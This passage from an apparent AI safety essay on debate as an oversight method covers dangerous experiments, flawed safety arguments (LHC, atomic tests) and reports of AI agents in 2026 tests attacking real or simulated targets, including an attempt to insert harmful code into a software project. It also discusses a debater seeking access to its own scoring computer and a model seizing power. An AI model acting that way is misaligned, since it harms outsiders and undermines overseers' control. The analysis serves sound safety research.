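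For example, suppose B is certain to lose one point, and knows of an experiment with a 1% chance of giving it 1,000 points. Asking for that experiment is worth

$$0.01 \times 1000 - 0.99 \times 1 \approx 9$$

points to B, even if the result would say nothing about the dispute. The 1,000 points could represent an experiment that gives the debater access to the computer that records its score.

A debater might propose a dangerous experiment for its side effects and offer a good scientific reason for it. The judge can ask the opponent for a procedure that would answer the same question with less access, less computing power or no internet connection, without having to work out the debater's motive. If each debater predicts the same result for the reduced version as for the original, the judge loses nothing by using it. Asking the opponent is less reliable when the debaters are copies of one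 system, because both may want the access and could benefit from it outside the debate, even though their rewards within the debate are zero-sum.

Other tests are dangerous to carry out, even when everyone involved is honest. A trial of a new drug can hurt its participants, and an AI agent under test can damage computers outside the test. The executor can often reduce this risk by isolating the test, using smaller doses or having a way to stop early.

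Isolating an experiment doesn't prevent people from misusing its result. If the debaters disagree about which of two methods would make a pathogen spread more easily, a well-contained laboratory could run the experiment safely and still produce dangerous knowledge. The executor could keep the details secret and tell the judge only which debater was right, but that might not be enough, since even learning that something is possible can encourage others to try it.

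### Arguing about safety before the run

A judge can usually correct a mistaken belief once the result comes in, but if the mistaken belief is that the experiment is safe, the harm may arrive with the result. The debaters therefore have to settle whether the experiment is safe before anyone runs it, which can be as hard as settling the original dispute.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes critics' fear that the Large Hadron Collider, then about to start up, might create a tiny black hole that would grow and swallow the Earth. Physicists had assumed that any such black hole would immediately evaporate, as Stephen Hawking's theory predicts. But two physicists had also suggested using black holes from a collider to test Hawking's theory, so an argument for the experiment's safety relied on a claim that the experiment might test.

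The designers of the first atomic bomb faced a similar question in 1942, when Edward Teller suggested that the heat of the explosion might start nuclear fusion in the air's nitrogen and ignite the whole atmosphere. The only direct test was to explode a bomb, so the physicists had to rely on calculation. Hans Bethe soon found unjustified assumptions in Teller's figures. Later calculations showed that the hot gas would always lose more energy as radiation than the fusing nitrogen would release. The first bomb exploded in July 1945 without igniting the air. When Teller and two colleagues wrote up the calculation the following year, they still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

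American bomb designers got a different calculation wrong in 1954. As Ord and colleagues recount, they expected the Castle Bravo test to release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT, and it released 15. They had left lithium-7's contribution out of their model, and it turned out to provide most of the energy. The fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers were experts in a well-developed science and knew how much was at stake.

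### How likely is the safety argument to be flawed?

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this is only the chance if the report's argument is sound. Writing $X$ for the catastrophe and $S$ for a sound argument, the full probability is

$$P(X) = P(X \mid S)\,P(S) + P(X \mid \neg S)\,P(\neg S).$$

In their example, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. Together these give a one in a million risk, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion, so lowering the report's figure would hardly change the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a physicist who spoke of a probability below $10^{-40}$ for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, but nobody can be nearly that sure of having made no mistake.

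One in a thousand may even be too low an estimate of the chance of error. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if they all examined papers as closely as the leading journals do. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong.

"Probing the Improbable" divides possible flaws into failures of theory, model and calculation, and debate exposes some of these better than others. An opponent can often find a mistake in a calculation by narrowing it down step by step. It can expose a faulty model, such as the one used to predict the yield of the Castle Bravo nuclear test, only if it thinks of what the model has left out. Both debaters may miss a flaw in the theory if finding it requires science they don't know. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin estimated from the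 Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. The estimate was far too low, partly because nobody yet knew that radioactivity produces heat. A rival who also didn't know this could have checked every line of Kelvin's work without finding the problem.

### An experiment that nature has already run

Sometimes the judge can find evidence about a dangerous experiment without running it. Before the LHC, some people feared that RHIC, a collider at Brookhaven in New York, might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years, many at higher energies, without converting it into strange matter.

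As with any substitute for an experiment, the next dispute is whether the evidence from the Moon applies to the collider. Anything a cosmic ray creates when it hits the Moon flies off at great speed, but two beams meeting head-on could leave something slow enough to react with ordinary matter. A 1999 analysis therefore considered collisions between cosmic rays in open space. Magnetic fields would slow any strange matter they produced, newly forming stars would absorb it, and the stars would then explode. The number of exploding stars that astronomers see therefore limits how much strange matter there can be. The analysis put the risk from RHIC below two in a billion per year.

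Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that argument. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the argument was meant to limit.

In 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw that the experts had missed in an important part of the case for running it. If such disasters were common, most planets would be gone, but anyone able to ask about the risk would still be living on one that had survived. The Earth's survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this using estimates of when planets form, and reached the still reassuring conclusion that the risk was below one in a trillion per year.

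A later analysis of black holes at the LHC guarded against such mistakes with a series of arguments, each covering the case where the previous one is wrong. First, several physical theories predict that the black holes would evaporate rapidly. If those theories are wrong, the black holes should still carry an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged ones that the Earth would have stopped. If they are somehow both stable and uncharged, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

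If two arguments are independent and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Real arguments often share a theory, so the improvement is usually smaller. Ord and colleagues also recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that one team try to assess the risk objectively while another tries to show that the danger is real, with the teams criticising each other in turn. This is close to a debate, except that the teams don't have to compete for a reward.

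### Can a debater call anything dangerous?

A dishonest debater can easily use the formula to block a test. Nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is if the safety argument fails, so the debater can suggest whatever figure it needs. Ord and colleagues show how demanding the standard can be. They suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the LHC, and that a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people. To stay within that limit, even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good argument for a figure that low, and concluded that the LHC's safety report should not be the final assessment of its safety.

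They considered the objection that this reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil. They replied that nobody knows of a way dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. The reply suggests that a debater who calls a test dangerous should have to describe how the harm would happen. The opponent can then dispute that account or change the procedure to prevent the harm. Under this rule, a debater who called the rerun in the accuracy dispute dangerous would have to explain how retraining a text classifier might hurt someone, which would be difficult.

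The rule will sometimes allow a dangerous test because nobody could have described beforehand how it would cause harm. That risk seems acceptable for tests that resemble thousands of earlier ones, but less so for a test that creates conditions that have never existed.

### A test that reached outsiders

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a cybersecurity test on AI agents. To find out what the agents could do, it ran them with access to the open internet and some of their safety filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unapproved action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, a model tried to get harmful code into a real software project. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and no real-world harm resulted.

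In a later account, AISI (2026) drew the lesson that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. This applies directly to debates about AI systems. Suppose the leaf claim is that a model stays within the limits it has been given. If the test is safe only when that claim is true, its safety depends on the claim in dispute, so the executor should use an environment that would be safe even if the claim were false.

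AISI later ran a similar test entirely in simulation, described in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Other language models simulated the outside world, so nothing the tested model did could reach a real person. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unapproved attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the July test in simulation to examine whether Anthropic's Mythos 5, the model in the most serious case, attacked only because it realised the targets weren't real, as someone defending it could argue. The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It had reasoned the same way in July, when the people were real. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking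 would harm real people.

A model that wrongly believes real people are simulated is dangerous even if it would behave well knowing the truth, which considerably weakens the excuse that it thought it was in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model mentions that the situation may be simulated. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, since a model might behave well only because it suspects a test.

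### Questions that only a disaster would answer

Some claims have no safe test. Suppose A says an AI system would try to seize power if it had a real chance of succeeding, and B says it wouldn't. Giving the system a real chance would settle the dispute, but if A is right, it might also cause the catastrophe everyone wants to avoid. The system may notice that a simulated chance isn't real, and a small-scale version may not tempt it.

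Random testing can't keep the debaters honest here either. The judge must never run the test, so $p$ is zero and there is no score to divide by $p$. Forecasts about the disaster itself therefore can't affect a debater's score. The judge can still score forecasts of smaller events that follow from the same reasoning. Ord and colleagues suggest something similar for risk estimates. If an estimate also implies how often minor accidents should happen, people can compare that rate with the accidents that have occurred. A's view of the AI system might imply, for example, that it will hide small mistakes or keep access it no longer needs. A good record on such forecasts is a reason to take A's larger claim more seriously, though it can't prove the claim.

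Even after all this, the judge may still be far from certain, and it should then be able to return a verdict of "undecided". Kovařík and Carey mention giving judges the option to ignore debates that are suspicious or uninformative. The case for using it is strongest when the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Suppose that releasing a dangerous system would cost 1,000 units and holding back a safe one would cost 10. Releasing it makes sense only if the probability $s$ that it is safe satisfies

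$$1000\,(1-s) < 10\,s,$$

which means that $s$ must be above 99%. A judge who is 90% confident that the system is safe would have to declare that side the winner if it could only pick one. Anyone who took the verdict as permission to release the system would be making a serious mistake.

If both debaters score zero when the judge can't decide, a debater who expects to lose has an incentive to make the dispute look impossible to settle, perhaps by calling every useful test dangerous. The designers can avoid this by keeping the reward separate from the announced verdict. For example, a judge who is 80% confident in A could give A 0.6 points and take 0.6 from B, while telling the people who asked the question that the matter is undecided. B would gain nothing from that announcement, so it would still have to argue its case.

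The people who asked the question may still have to act. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that when a choice can't be avoided, doing nothing is one of the options, and the only probabilities available may be rough and disputed. In the example above, somebody has to either release the system or hold it back. The judge should therefore report its 90% along with the verdict, and say which experiment would have settled the question and why nobody ran it. If a cheaper or safer version of that experiment appears later, the debate can resume from there.
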